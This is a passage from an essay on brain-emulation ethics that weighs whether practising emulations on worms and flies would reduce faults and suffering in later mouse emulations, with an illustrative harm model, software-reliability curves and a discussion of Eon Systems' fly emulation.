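| Start | 0.50 | 4 Hz |
| 10 minutes | 0.55 | 4.5 Hz |
| 60 minutes | 0.91 | 22 Hz |
| 70 minutes | above 1 | no stable rate |

This emulation would pass a ten-minute test. If the model ran at 1/120th of natural speed, the modellers would have to wait nearly six days to see the breakdown. Flies learn too, but researchers have traced much of their learning about smells to the mushroom body, where dopamine weakens particular synapses, which is a different rule in a different kind of circuit. Practice on flies would still teach modellers to include long runs in their tests, and that may be its most valuable lesson about learning.

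The last group of mammalian faults comes from the size of the computation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse model with fairly simple neurons needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, whereas the largest graphics processors they considered hold 288 gigabytes. Modellers would therefore have to split the brain across at least four to seven processors, and more for greater detail. A late or lost message between processors could then cause silence or false synchrony.

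A fly model fits on one graphics processor, so normally it would never show this fault, but researchers can practise by deliberately spreading the model over more processors than it needs. Wang and colleagues did something similar by running it as eight parallel processes that exchanged spikes once every millisecond. Every connection in their model has a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, so no spike could arrive late. In cortex, some signals between neighbouring neurons take less than a millisecond, so exchanging spikes at that interval could delay them. Their test also stimulated only about 20 sugar-sensing neurons and activated a few hundred others, which puts little strain on communication. A useful rehearsal for the mouse would give the fly model varied, short delays and far more activity, even if it no longer resembled a real fly brain.

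### Learning function from structure

The best argument for practising on small animals, and a central part of Zanichelli and colleagues' strategy, is that it could supply the rules for inferring a mouse neuron's function from its structure. For a synapse, let *s* stand for everything a microscope can measure, such as its size, its receptors and the types of neuron it joins, and let *k* be its strength. Researchers would measure both in small animals and fit a function *h* such that *k* ≈ *h*(*s*). In the mouse they would measure only *s* and calculate *k*. They could do the same for neurons, predicting ion channels from a cell's shape and molecules. If this worked, practice on flies would prevent thousands of calibration failures in a later mouse emulation, including many of the doubtful kinds.

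There is some direct evidence that structure predicts function. In 2021 Holler's team recorded from connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same synapses with an electron microscope, and found that larger synapses were reliably stronger. If researchers can learn the rule for mouse synapses from mouse tissue, they have less need to practise on flies. Small animals would still let them test whether a whole emulated brain behaves correctly once every synapse has its predicted strength, which they can't do with slices.

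The strategy assumes that microscopy can reveal whatever determines a synapse's strength. Electron microscopy shows little chemistry, so this depends on newer methods. One of them, which swells the tissue and stains it repeatedly, has shown more than 20 proteins in the same piece of mouse brain, but nobody has yet done this for a whole brain. The strategy also assumes that the mouse's synapses fall within the range of sizes and types measured in small animals. Above all, it assumes that *h* is the same function in a fly as in a mouse, or that it differs in a way researchers can correct for.

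That last assumption matters more than the precision of the measurements. If a mouse neuron has 10,000 synapses of similar strength and the rule gets each one wrong by a random 50%, the errors mostly cancel, and the total input is off by only about 0.5%. In a group with feedback of 0.95, this would change the firing rate from 40 Hz to about 44 Hz. But if the rule is almost perfect for each synapse and makes every excitatory one 5% too strong because researchers fitted it to flies, the errors don't cancel, and the firing rate would rise towards 800 Hz. A species difference is likely to produce this kind of shared error.

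Modellers could reduce the danger by taking only relative strengths from the fly and setting the overall scale with recordings from mice. Shiu and colleagues did something similar with their single constant. Modellers would need at least one recording for each important circuit, and perhaps for each pair of cell types. This is realistic near the surface of the cortex but much harder in deep regions, including some that matter for pain and fear.

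Before anyone ran a mouse emulation, researchers could test the strategy by fitting the rule *h* to flies and zebrafish larvae, then using it to predict synapse strengths already measured in slices of mouse cortex. The strongest case for transfer would fail if *h* did no better than giving every synapse the average strength, or if its errors all ran in one direction and varied unpredictably between cell types. If a rule fitted to flies couldn't predict zebrafish synapses, there would be little point in trying the mouse. Success in cortical slices would be good evidence for cortex, but not for the rest of the brain.

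Lessons from emulating zebrafish larvae would probably carry over to mammals better than lessons from flies. Zebrafish are vertebrates, their neurons spike as mammalian neurons do, and their brains have layered structures and more pronounced plasticity than a worm's. But the features that make a lesson from a fish more likely to hold for a mouse also make the fish more likely to feel something. Practising on fish instead of flies would therefore produce more transferable lessons but lose some of the welfare advantage of practising on small animals.

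### Calibration problems in rat and mouse cortex

Modellers of mammalian cortex have already run into some of these faults. In 2015 Markram and colleagues, of the Swiss Blue Brain Project, published a reconstruction of a small piece of a young rat's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The team had no connectome, so they placed model neurons in a virtual volume, inferred connections from where their branches came close together, and then removed some to match measured densities.

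Changing the amount of calcium in the fluid around the simulated neurons changed the behaviour of the whole network. Calcium flows into a neuron at the synapse and triggers the release of transmitter. At about 2 millimolar, the high level that experimenters commonly use for brain slices, the neurons fired in synchronised bursts. At around 1.2 millimolar, which is closer to the level in a living brain, they fired asynchronously, as neurons in an awake animal mostly do. The transition between the two patterns was sharp. Lower calcium weakens some connections more than others, so it alters the balance of excitation and inhibition as well as the overall strength of the synapses.

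Synaptic strengths measured in slices could all be accurate for the slice and wrong for the living animal, and the emulation would then fire in synchrony even with a perfect simulator. Practice on flies would probably not have exposed this problem. Shiu and colleagues' model contains no calcium, and its taste circuit has too little activity for a comparable transition. A more detailed fly model could have shown that the fluid in a laboratory dish can distort measurements, but not where rat cortex switches from one state to the other.

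The project's later model, from 2024, covers 36 cubic millimetres with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Unlike a whole-brain fly model, it lacks the large amount of input that a piece of cortex normally receives from elsewhere, so the modellers replaced the missing excitatory synapses with random input and calibrated it until the spontaneous activity looked realistic. They also transferred data between species and ages, filling gaps in their rat data with measurements from mice and gaps in their data on young animals with measurements from adults. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac has criticised the project for producing a brain that is realistic only in a statistical sense.

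Billeh and colleagues (2020), at the Allen Institute, had more data from the circuit they were modelling, a column of mouse visual cortex. They modelled about 52,000 neurons with detailed shapes and surrounded them with 179,000 simpler ones, so that the detailed neurons near the edge would still have neighbours. A separate module turned any film into the spikes that the thalamus, a relay station, would send to the cortex. They then adjusted the connections layer by layer until the simulated neurons fired at about the rates that electrodes had recorded in live mice.

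The model reproduced several features of the mice's responses to moving stripes, and later experiments confirmed some of its predictions about the wiring. But in 2023 Rimehaug's team found that it didn't match a different measurement from the same kind of recording, the pattern of electric current flowing into and out of neurons at each depth of the cortex. The team improved the model by changing connection strengths and adding feedback connections, which bring signals back from other visual areas. The original model had both a calibration failure and a fidelity error, since its firing rates were roughly right but the currents behind them were wrong.

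Practice on flies might have helped a modeller catch the problem with the currents, but not the missing feedback. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 models and showed that networks can do the same task almost equally well with different inner workings. A modeller who knew this would have checked the currents early. But the missing feedback was a feature of the mouse's cortex, so no fly model could have contained it. A modeller who had worked only with complete fly brains might even have been less alert to missing inputs, because a complete brain has few of them.

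These three models also suggest practising on a model of a small piece of mammalian cortex. For faults in the balance of excitation and inhibition, in dendrites or in cortical learning, it is much closer to the eventual target than any fly. Asimov Press gives a column of about 50,000 neurons as an example of how far mouse models have progressed. A column with no body, brainstem or model of itself seems unlikely to suffer on Metzinger's conditions, although nobody can rule it out. A welfare policy that allowed only worm and fly practice before a whole mouse would exclude this option.

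### Mouse work in 2025

In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, together with recordings of about 75,000 neurons from the same mouse. Researchers can now test rules about structure and function directly in a mammal. Until recently, the ability to run such tests was a strong reason to prefer flies. But by January 2025 people had proofread only about 1,700 axons, under 2% of the neurons, so the wiring of most neurons still contains errors made by the reconstruction software.

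A separate team, also led by a researcher named Wang, did not use wiring data. They recorded 67,000 neurons in visual cortex for 900 minutes while mice watched natural films, and trained a neural network to predict the activity. They trained one part of the network, the core, on data from eight mice together. When they froze this core and retrained only the parts specific to each mouse, it predicted activity better than networks trained separately on each animal. The simulated neurons also developed the same preferences for orientation and position as the real ones.

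This is good evidence that some lessons carry over between mice, whereas the attempt with zebrafish failed. But the network is a simulation, not an emulation, because its connections aren't the mouse's, and its accurate predictions could easily lead to a false pass. Experience with the fly games should make modellers wary of that mistake.

Some tracing methods have also been developed directly in mice. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, labelled neurons in the mouse hippocampus with combinations of 18 proteins. This let software match pieces of one neuron across gaps of hundreds of microns and made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as with a single colour. If methods like this scale up, they will fix splits and merges in mice without help from flies. They would not correct errors in the balance of excitation and inhibition or in the rules of learning, so a cheaper connectome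 could bring the first mouse emulation closer while leaving the most dangerous faults in place.

### The share of faults a fly can reveal

Nobody has counted the faults in a mammalian emulation, so the figures below for how many a fly could reveal are guesses based on the cases above. A fly "reveals" a fault if researchers could find it in a fly model and expect the repair to hold in a mouse.

| Kind of fault | Share of all faults | Share of these that a fly could reveal | Contribution |
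|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and tests | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| Values and signals that differ between species | 30% | 25% | 7.5% |
| Faults that only mammals have | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| **Total** | 100% | | **39%** |

The central estimate is therefore that practising on worms and flies would reveal about 40% of the faults in mammalian emulations. If faults in the tools were only 25% of the total and faults unique to mammals were 45%, the estimate would fall to about 29%. If those shares were 55% and 20%, it would rise to about 49%. Practising on worms alone might reveal around 20%, nearly all of them faults in the tools that practising on flies would also reveal.

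The plan to learn function from structure would mainly affect the middle row. If the learned rule let a fly emulation reveal 60% of the faults there instead of 25%, the total would rise to about 50%. This gain would be real but smaller than the plan's ambition suggests, because the rule would do little for learning, missing inputs or communication between processors.

Practising on flies would probably reveal a smaller share of the faults most likely to cause distress. A simulator bug often disrupts the whole network, so a modeller usually notices it quickly. The local faults more likely to cause distress tend to come from peptides, the strengths of particular synapses or the balance of excitation and inhibition. If 15% of the distressing faults lie in the tools, 40% in values that differ between species and 45% in features that only mammals have, then with the same chances of detection,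 practising on a fly would reveal a little under a quarter of them.

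## How much mammalian suffering practice could prevent

Practice on flies could spare emulated mice some faulty runs, but the fly runs may also do a little harm. Nobody has measured either quantity, and no published work weighs one against the other. The model below is therefore a reconstruction, and all its numbers are illustrative. It is mainly useful for finding out which unknowns matter most.

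### A simple model of harm

In the model, one harm unit is the expected suffering in one faulty mouse run, allowing for the chance that the emulated mouse feels nothing.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| *D* | Faulty mouse runs if nobody practises first | 200 |
| *c* | Share of the faults behind those runs that a fly can reveal | 0.4 |
| *f* | Share of these revealable faults that researchers find and fix | 0.8 |
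| *n* | Number of fly runs | 5,000 |
| *k* | Harm of one fly run, in harm units | 1/1,000 |

Net harm prevented = *D*·*c*·*f* − *n*·*k*

With these values, 80 of the 200 faulty mouse runs come from faults that a fly emulation can reveal. Researchers fix 80% of those faults, which prevents 64 faulty mouse runs and 64 units of harm. The 5,000 fly runs cause 5 units of harm, so the net reduction is 59 units. The other 136 faulty mouse runs would still happen, so practice prevents a little less than a third of the mouse harm.

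Practice prevents as much harm as it causes when 5,000 fly runs do 64 units of harm, which happens when *k* is about 1/78. The next table shows the results if flies reveal far fewer faults, or if a fly run does much more harm, than in the first example.

| *c* | *k* | Harm prevented | Harm of fly runs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1/1,000 | 64 | 5 | 59 |
| 0.1 | 1/1,000 | 16 | 5 | 11 |
| 0.4 | 1/50 | 64 | 100 | −36 |
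| 0.1 | 1/50 | 16 | 100 | −84 |

A low *c* shrinks the gain and lowers the break-even *k* from 1/78 to about 1/313. The value of 0.4 for *c* comes from the rough comparison of fly and mammalian faults, which also suggested that flies would reveal a little under a quarter of the faults most likely to cause distress. Since the model counts suffering, the lower share is the better value for *c*. With *c* at 0.235, practice prevents about 38 units, for a net gain of about 33.

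*k* is much more uncertain than *c* and could be anywhere from almost zero to 1 or more. It combines how likely an emulated fly is to feel anything, compared with a mouse in a faulty run, and how bad its experience would be compared with the mouse's. In the earlier example of a good fly emulation and a crude mouse emulation, the fly had a 5% chance of feeling anything and the mouse 4.5%. On those figures, 5,000 practice runs would break even if the fly's experience were about 1/87 as bad as the mouse's. Scaling harm by the number of neurons would set *k* at 1/500 and give a net gain of 54, but neuron counts are a poor guide to what an animal can feel.

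Starting with worms could reduce any suffering caused by the practice itself. Worm runs would mostly reveal faults in the tools. Fly runs would reveal those faults too, but are more likely to involve feeling. A team could find as many as possible in worms and use flies only for the rest.

### Counting runs or counting time

Researchers can easily exceed five thousand fly runs. Shiu and colleagues simulated each experiment on their fly model 30 times, for one second each. In one part of the study, they silenced 200 neurons, one at a time, at eight different levels of sugar input. If each combination of neuron and sugar level counts as an experiment, that makes 48,000 runs. At 1/1,000 of a harm unit each, they would cause 48 units of harm, three-quarters of the harm that practice prevents in the first example.

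Computing time won't limit the number of these runs either. Each takes about five minutes on a single processor thread, so a machine with 64 threads could finish all 48,000 in under three days.

But these 48,000 runs together contain only about 13 hours of simulated time. If a *k* of 1/1,000 describes a ten-minute run, they are equivalent to 80 such runs and amount to 0.08 units. Simulated time is therefore a better measure than the number of runs. One fly emulation running continuously for a year would contain about 52,600 ten-minute stretches. If each were as bad as a practice run, the emulation would amount to about 53 units. A few long-running emulations, which researchers might want for studying learning, could do more harm than tens of thousands of short tests.

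### Diminishing returns

In the examples so far, researchers fix 80% of the revealable faults no matter how many fly runs they do. In reality they would probably find the common faults early and the rare ones slowly. Software testers have the same problem, and Goel and Okumoto published a formula for it in 1979.

Let *m* be the expected number of faults found after testing for a time *t*, and let *a* be the number that unlimited testing would find. As *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) sets out, the formula follows if testers find faults at a rate proportional to the number still left:

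d*m*/d*t* = *b*(*a* − *m*), which gives *m*(*t*) = *a*(1 − e^(−*bt*))

Replacing time with the number of fly runs and dividing by *a* gives the share of faults found:

*f* = 1 − e^(−*bn*)

Here *b* is roughly the chance that researchers find a particular remaining fault in a single run. For them to find 80% of the faults in 5,000 runs, *b* must be about 0.00032, or 1 in 3,100. They would then find 80% of the remaining faults in each further 5,000 runs.

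| Fly runs in total | *f* | Harm prevented | Gain from the latest 5,000 runs | Cost of the latest 5,000 runs | Net in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.8 | 64 | 64 | 5 | 59 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 | 76.8 | 12.8 | 5 | 66.8 |
| 15,000 | 0.992 | 79.4 | 2.6 | 5 | 64.4 |

A second 5,000 runs prevents 12.8 more units of harm and causes 5, so it is worth doing. A third 5,000 also causes 5 but prevents only 2.6, so it isn't. The best stopping point is where one more run would prevent exactly as much harm as it causes, so that *D*·*c*·*b*·e^(−*bn*) = *k*. With these inputs, that is about 10,100 runs. If flies can reveal only 10% of the faults, the best stopping point falls to about 5,800 runs.

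Under the formula, if *k* is 1/50, a programme of 5,000 runs does more harm than it prevents, but stopping after about 800 runs gives a net gain of about 2 units, because the early runs find faults faster. The first run does more harm than it prevents only if *k* is above about 1/39. The break-even of 1/78 therefore applies to a programme of 5,000 runs, and a smaller programme could be justified at a higher *k*.

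Companies use the same curve to decide when to release software, weighing the cost of more testing against the cost of failures under warranty. The chance of seeing no new failure over a further period is e^(−*x*), where *x* is the number of new faults the curve predicts for that period. Suppose a fly could reveal 20 faults and a team has done 10,000 runs. On average 0.8 faults remain, and the team should expect to find 0.22 faults in the next 1,000 runs, which gives an 80% chance of finding none. Even if the team finds none, there is still about a 44% chance that a fly could reveal at least one more fault. A team could therefore easily meet a pass condition of 1,000 clean fly runs with a fault still in the model.

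### When faults hide one another

Goel and Okumoto's formula applies only under optimistic conditions. *Modelling Open-Source Software Reliability Incorporating Swarm Intelligence-Based Techniques* (2024) gives a version that assumes testers fix the cause of each failure instantly and never introduce a new fault. Brain modellers are unlikely to meet these conditions. For example, a modeller who strengthens a synapse to make up for a missing peptide hides the original fault and adds a new one.

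Faults take longer to remove when some repairs fail. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025), a paper on predicting outages in machine-learning services, describes a variant in which this happens. If only half the repairs worked in the fly model, the first 5,000 runs would remove 55% of the revealable faults instead of 80%, and practice would prevent 44 units.

Faults can also hide each other. Ohba, who worked on software reliability in the 1980s, objected that faults aren't independent because the parts of a program depend on one another. *Improving the Testability of Object-oriented Software during Testing and Debugging Processes* (2013) describes his model, in which testers can't detect some faults until they have removed others. A brain model could easily behave like this, since errors in a neuron's outgoing synapses stay hidden while the neuron is silent.

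Testers sometimes find faults slowly at first and faster later, which gives an S-shaped curve. One such curve is *f* = 1 − (1 + *bn*)e^(−*bn*). *Three-Stage Adjusted Regression Forecasting (TSARF) for Software Defect Prediction* (2024) attributes the slow start to late reporting and to faults that mask others. If *b* is adjusted so that researchers still find 80% of the faults in 5,000 runs, the first 1,000 runs prevent about 10 units, compared with 22 under the original formula. A team that judged its practice at that point would think it less than half as useful as the original formula suggests. The curve hardly changes when the team should stop, since a second 5,000 runs would prevent 14.6 more units and a third only 1.3.

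A curve without an upper limit can change that decision. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) describes Musa and Okumoto's alternative, in which the number of failures keeps growing with the logarithm of testing time. Fitted to the same 64 units after 5,000 runs and 76.8 after 10,000, this curve predicts that a third 5,000 runs would prevent 7.6 more units, which makes them worth doing. The two curves match for the first two batches and differ only in what they predict for the next. To choose between them, a team would need to record each fault it found in the fly model and the run in which it appeared, which would take almost no extra work.

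### What the model leaves out

The biggest omission is that practice could leave mouse emulations half-corrected, making the remaining faulty runs worse. In the first example, 136 faulty mouse runs remain after practice. If each did 43% more harm on average than it would have done without practice, the net gain would disappear. An increase that large is easy to imagine, because in the earlier invented comparison the half-corrected run did six times as much expected harm as the crude one. This possibility threatens the argument more than any plausible error in the number of fly runs.

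The model also assumes that each faulty mouse run has only one fault. That is reasonable if a team runs the emulation, finds one fault, repairs it and tries again, because each fault fixed in advance saves one attempt. It doesn't fit a team that launches 200 runs together. One of those runs might have both a simulator bug that flies could have revealed and a fault in cortical learning that they could not, so it would still be faulty after the bug was fixed. With the first example's inputs, practice removes any given fault with a probability of 0.32. If each run had two independent faults, practice would remove every fault from about 20 of the 200 runs. If each had three, it would do so for about 7, and the 5 units spent on flies would be nearly as large as the gain. Running mouse emulations one at a time could therefore matter as much as practising on flies.

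Practice can also spread a fault, because researchers may trust a tool that worked in a simpler animal. Wang and colleagues' fly model exchanged spikes between processes once every millisecond, which is too slow for some signals in mouse cortex. If a team copied that setting into a mouse emulation, every run could contain the same timing error. Suppose there is a 6% chance that researchers adopt a shared tool with such a fault and that it spoils 1,000 mouse runs before anyone notices. The expected harm is 60 units, slightly more than the net gain. Once someone finds the fault, though, one repair protects every laboratory that uses the tool.

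However, the model omits any benefit practice might have in shortening the runs that still go wrong. An automatic limit that stopped a runaway early could reduce the harm of a faulty run without removing the fault. If such limits halved the harm of the 136 remaining runs, they would prevent 68 units, more than all the repairs together. A team could write these limits without any practice on flies, but a fly emulation is a good place to test them, because researchers can deliberately cause a runaway in it at little risk.

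### The living animals behind the numbers

The model is entirely software, but Zanichelli and colleagues explain that modellers need recordings from living animals to fit its parameters and check the result. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports a talk in which Sandberg said that simulations can't replace animal tests until they are accurate, and that making them accurate will probably require animal tests.

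Studies of worms and flies already use many animals. One team imaged about 60 freely moving worms for roughly 1,000 minutes in total. Simeon's team used 284 worms and found that doubling the data cut the prediction error by a factor of about 1.57. The estimate of 8,400 worms is based on that trend. Cowley's team filmed 459 pairs of courting flies, after silencing one of 23 types of visual neuron in the males, to train a model of how each type affects behaviour.

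Shiu and colleagues' model had only one adjustable number, but they used at least 1,060 live flies to check its predictions about which of 106 cell types move the proboscis. They anaesthetised the flies with carbon dioxide, fixed them to glass slides with nail polish and gave them two hours to recover. For the tests with water, they kept flies in a drying chamber for three hours to make them thirsty. To image some neurons, they glued the fly's head in place and cut its oesophagus. Fitting a model with few parameters therefore saves fewer animals than it seems to, because researchers still have to test the model.

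The same illustrative chances of feeling can be used to express the harm to these animals in harm units. They were 10% for a real fly and 5% for an emulated one, so a live fly counts as two emulated fly runs if its experience is equally bad. The harm to the 1,060 flies is then about 2 units, compared with a gain of 59. For mice, the chances were 90% for a real mouse and 4.5% for a crude emulation, so a live mouse that suffered as badly as an emulated one would count for 20 units. The whole net gain from practice would then equal the harm to about three live mice, or about 30 if an ordinary recording session were only a tenth as bad as a faulty run.

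Doubt about whether software can feel makes live mice matter even more relative to emulated ones. If there were only a 10% chance that software could feel, a live mouse would count for 200 units. A sceptic about digital suffering should therefore judge practice mainly by whether it saves live mice.

Practice could prevent some suffering by making experiments more efficient. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure how strongly the fly's neurons affect one another, which the connectome doesn't show. Experimenters would stimulate neurons with light and use the response to estimate a linear model of the brain. The review *Connectomes* explains that the method treats the light as an "instrumental variable". Two neurons may be active together because a third drives both, but if experimenters choose when to switch on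 the light, any response that follows it must come from the neuron it stimulated.

The method requires fewer experiments because it starts from the wiring. The fly has about 140,000 neurons and so nearly 20 billion possible one-way pairs, but only about 0.01% of those pairs have a synapse. If neurons without a synapse have little direct effect on each other, experimenters need to measure only about 2 million pairs, 10,000 times fewer. A method that started from the wiring alone would tend to miss signals like the peptides that the neuron RID releases in the worm. But if researchers could refine the method in flies and then apply it to a mouse connectome, they might need far fewer mice.

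Sharing data also reduces the number of animals needed. *Causal-fate dynamics of unrealized influence* (2026) describes a worm model that uses the Princeton team's public measurements, with 23,180 usable pairs of neurons, instead of new recordings. But the modellers fitted part of the model to the same measurements they used to evaluate it. Reused data can replace new animals for fitting, but an independent test needs recordings that the modellers haven't used.

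Some people hope that finished emulations will make up for the harm to the animals that researchers used to build them. According to Live Science, virtual animals might replace real ones in scientific and medical research. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), which introduces a talk by Sandberg, describes an emulation as "the ideal lab animal" but adds that an experiment too painful for a real animal may be too painful for its copy. Fly emulations could replace some experiments on flies fairly soon, but they can't replace the mouse recordings that a mouse emulation needs.

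For now, practice on flies mostly adds to the number of live flies used and spares few mice. A project could change that by setting a limit on live mice at the start and using fly work to decide which mouse recordings it can do without. For example, modellers could find out in flies how many recordings per cell type a model needs before further recordings stop improving its predictions, then use that result to plan the mouse experiments. Sparing even a handful of mice this way could prevent as much harm as practice would by avoiding all the faulty runs of mouse emulations.

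## The objection that a careful order only postpones the harm

According to this objection, practising on flies spares so little suffering that the order of species hardly matters. It combines three claims. Nearly all the suffering would come from the many mouse emulations that people would run once the method worked. Success with flies would make those emulations more likely. Starting them a few years later would not help the emulated mice. No published work seems to make all three claims about brain emulation, so this version of the objection is a reconstruction. But other writers have made some of these claims about related subjects, and a company that wants to emulate a mouse has provided some evidence for the second.

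### Harm from ordinary use

In the first example of the harm model, practice on flies prevented a net 59 harm units, where one unit is the expected suffering in one faulty mouse run. The example ended when the mouse emulation worked, but laboratories would then presumably start using it, for instance to test drugs. Suppose they run it 10,000 times and each run adds one unit. A run could cause that much harm even without faults, because a better emulation is more likely to feel whatever a mouse would feel in its situation. With the 200 faulty runs during development, the total is 10,200 units, and practice prevents 0.6% of it.

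The share of suffering that practice prevents stays small over a wide range of assumptions. If each later run caused only 0.2 units of suffering, practice would still prevent less than 3% of the total. It would prevent a large share only if people hardly used the finished emulation.

McKeown (2023), in *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*, weighs a similar choice about cerebral organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from human stem cells. Researchers could deliberately create conscious organoids to learn what makes them conscious, so that later researchers could stay below that point. This would cause some suffering now to prevent more later, as practice on flies might. McKeown accepts that fewer organoids would suffer, but he rejects the plan because useful research will need increasingly brain-like tissue, and researchers can study some disorders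 only by causing stress. He puts treatments for people first, so he would rather continue the research and accept the risk.

The same difficulty applies to emulated mice. Researchers who test painkillers on one want it to be in pain, so removing every fault from the emulation won't prevent that pain. If functionalists are right, modellers also can't avoid the problem by leaving out whatever makes a mouse feel, because the model would then no longer be a faithful emulation of the mouse.

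The first claim is therefore probably right about where most of the harm lies, but it doesn't make practice pointless. In the example, the fly runs cause 5 units of harm and prevent 64, whether people later run the mouse emulation ten times or ten million times.

The size of the later harm matters more to people choosing where to put their effort. A rule that made the 10,000 later runs 1% less harmful would prevent 100 units of harm, more than practice does. An animal welfare group with time for one campaign should probably campaign for that rule. Modellers seldom face this choice, because they would do much of the fly work anyway for scientific reasons.

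The 0.6% figure is also based on the assumption that practice helps only during development. Later runs would all use copies of the same emulation, so an unnoticed fault would be present in all of them. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a fault, perhaps slightly too much excitation in a pain pathway, and that it adds 0.2 units to each run. The expected harm is 10% × 0.2 × 10,000, or 200 units. If practice on flies cuts the chance to 6%, it prevents a further 80 units, which is more than it prevents during development.

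That figure is near the top of the plausible range. A fall from 10% to 6% means that flies can reveal 40% of such faults and that researchers fix all of them. If researchers fix 80%, as in the harm model, practice saves 64 units. If flies also reveal only a little under a quarter of the faults that cause distress, it saves about 38 units. Even 38 may be too high, because a fault that goes unnoticed throughout the development of a mouse emulation is more likely than most to be one that only mammals have. Practice could also raise the chance of an inherited fault by spreading a faulty tool.

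### Eon Systems' fly and its plan for a mouse

On 7 March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, released a video of a simulated fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and then ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years and eventually a human one. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, posted the day after the video, Andregg (2026), who runs the company, called the fly "a real uploaded animal". He wrote that nobody knows what its experience is, and that people who build such beings have to care about them, starting "at the smallest scale".

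Eon Systems assembled its virtual fly mostly from parts other researchers had published. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) lists Shiu and colleagues' brain model, Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model, and the simulated body NeuroMechFly. Every 15 milliseconds of simulated time, the program passes signals from the brain to the body and sensory signals back. Simulated dust, for example, activates touch neurons in the antennae, and these activate the neurons that start grooming.

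The model's brain controls the body through only a few descending neurons, which carry signals to the nerve cord, while a real fly has more than 1,000. One pair of cell types steers and another type sets the speed, while separate software that learned to imitate walking flies moves the legs. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. The team calls the simulated fly's visual signals "decorative" because they barely influence what it does. The model also can't learn.

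Andregg claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for the fly. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант, traces this number to Shiu and colleagues' tests of their brain model, which had no body and covered only feeding and grooming. The article also reports that the 95% figure Futurism repeated came from Eon's announcements and does not appear in the original paper.

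Within three weeks Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington had posted a pointed reply. They connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to the same simulated fly body and trained a small network to translate the worm's activity into leg movements. The fly walked convincingly, although more neurons drive a real fly's legs than the worm has in total. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, says in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network might do the same. Philip Shiu, who now leads engineering at Eon, told the magazine that its fly "is not a full blown copy of a fly" and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name.

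By mid-October 2026, Eon had not yet published a peer-reviewed account of how it joined the parts, according to Троицкий вариант. It had raised $3.5 million in December 2025 and still named the mouse as its next goal. Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder, says in M2now's *Flies In The Machine* that the team is already collecting the wiring data and recordings it needs for a mouse.

The two-year schedule is hard to believe. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* reports that E11 Bio, the non-profit that labels mouse neurons with proteins, expects a mouse connectome alone to cost $100 million and take five years from when its tools are complete. Eon's $3.5 million would cover 3.5% of that. But the plan shows that a company can go straight from an unfinished fly emulation to a mouse. Neither Andregg's post nor the technical account specifies a result that Eon must achieve in the fly first, so Eon follows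 the order of species but not the policy of practising first.

### How fly work could speed up mouse work

There is good evidence that people use work on flies to argue for work on mice. Wissner-Gross wrote, in a post that Futurism quotes, that once a fly's brain can control a simulated body, the mouse becomes a question "of scale, not of kind". E11 Bio (2024) cited simulations of the fly's circuits in its case for mapping a mouse's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues, including Shiu, also counted on work with small animals to help justify funding for work on mammals.

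Even a small effect would matter. If success with flies raised the chance of the 10,000 later mouse runs by 0.6 of a percentage point, that would add 60 expected units of harm and cancel the 59 that practice saves. Including the 80 units saved by avoiding the inherited fault raises the break-even to about 1.4 points. If flies reveal only a little under a quarter of the distressing faults, practice saves about 33 units during development, and a third of a point is enough to cancel them. A convincing fly emulation could easily raise the chance by more than that.

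Starting the same runs earlier can also increase the total harm. Suppose laboratories will carry out 10,000 mouse runs at 1,000 a year, and lawmakers will introduce protections on a fixed date, halving the harm of each later run. Starting a year earlier then means 1,000 more runs happen without the protections, which adds 500 units of harm. At that rate, starting only six weeks earlier cancels the 59-unit reduction.

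However, fly research is not the only reason people might emulate mice. NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* describes BRAIN CONNECTS, a programme already under way that aims to map the wiring of the entire mouse brain. Leong (2026) reports in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* that Google is considering fish and mice as its next targets. If the mouse connectome is mapped anyway, fly work can only change how soon someone tries to run a model based on it, and how well they do so.

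Honest fly work could also delay a mouse emulation if its funders are already optimistic. Suppose a funder pays only for projects it thinks have more than a 50% chance of working. If it gives a mouse emulation a 30% chance, it won't pay for one, but a fly emulation that passes hard tests might raise its estimate to 60%. A funder that starts at 60% would pay without any practice on flies, but a failed fly emulation might change its mind. Eon has already decided to emulate a mouse, so honest results from flies could only persuade it to wait.

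A false pass in flies can attract money for a mouse emulation as easily as a real one. This would be the worst case for welfare, since it would add mouse runs without preventing any faulty ones. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critical blog post, quotes a neuroscientist who asked Eon for extraordinary evidence, "not just cool visuals". Investors may not know enough to ask for such evidence. Untapped Ventures, a firm that has invested in Eon, says that a map of a whole mouse brain, with about 75 million neurons, is finished. The firm seems to mean the MICrONS map, which covers only a cubic millimetre.

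### Whether later use is all harm

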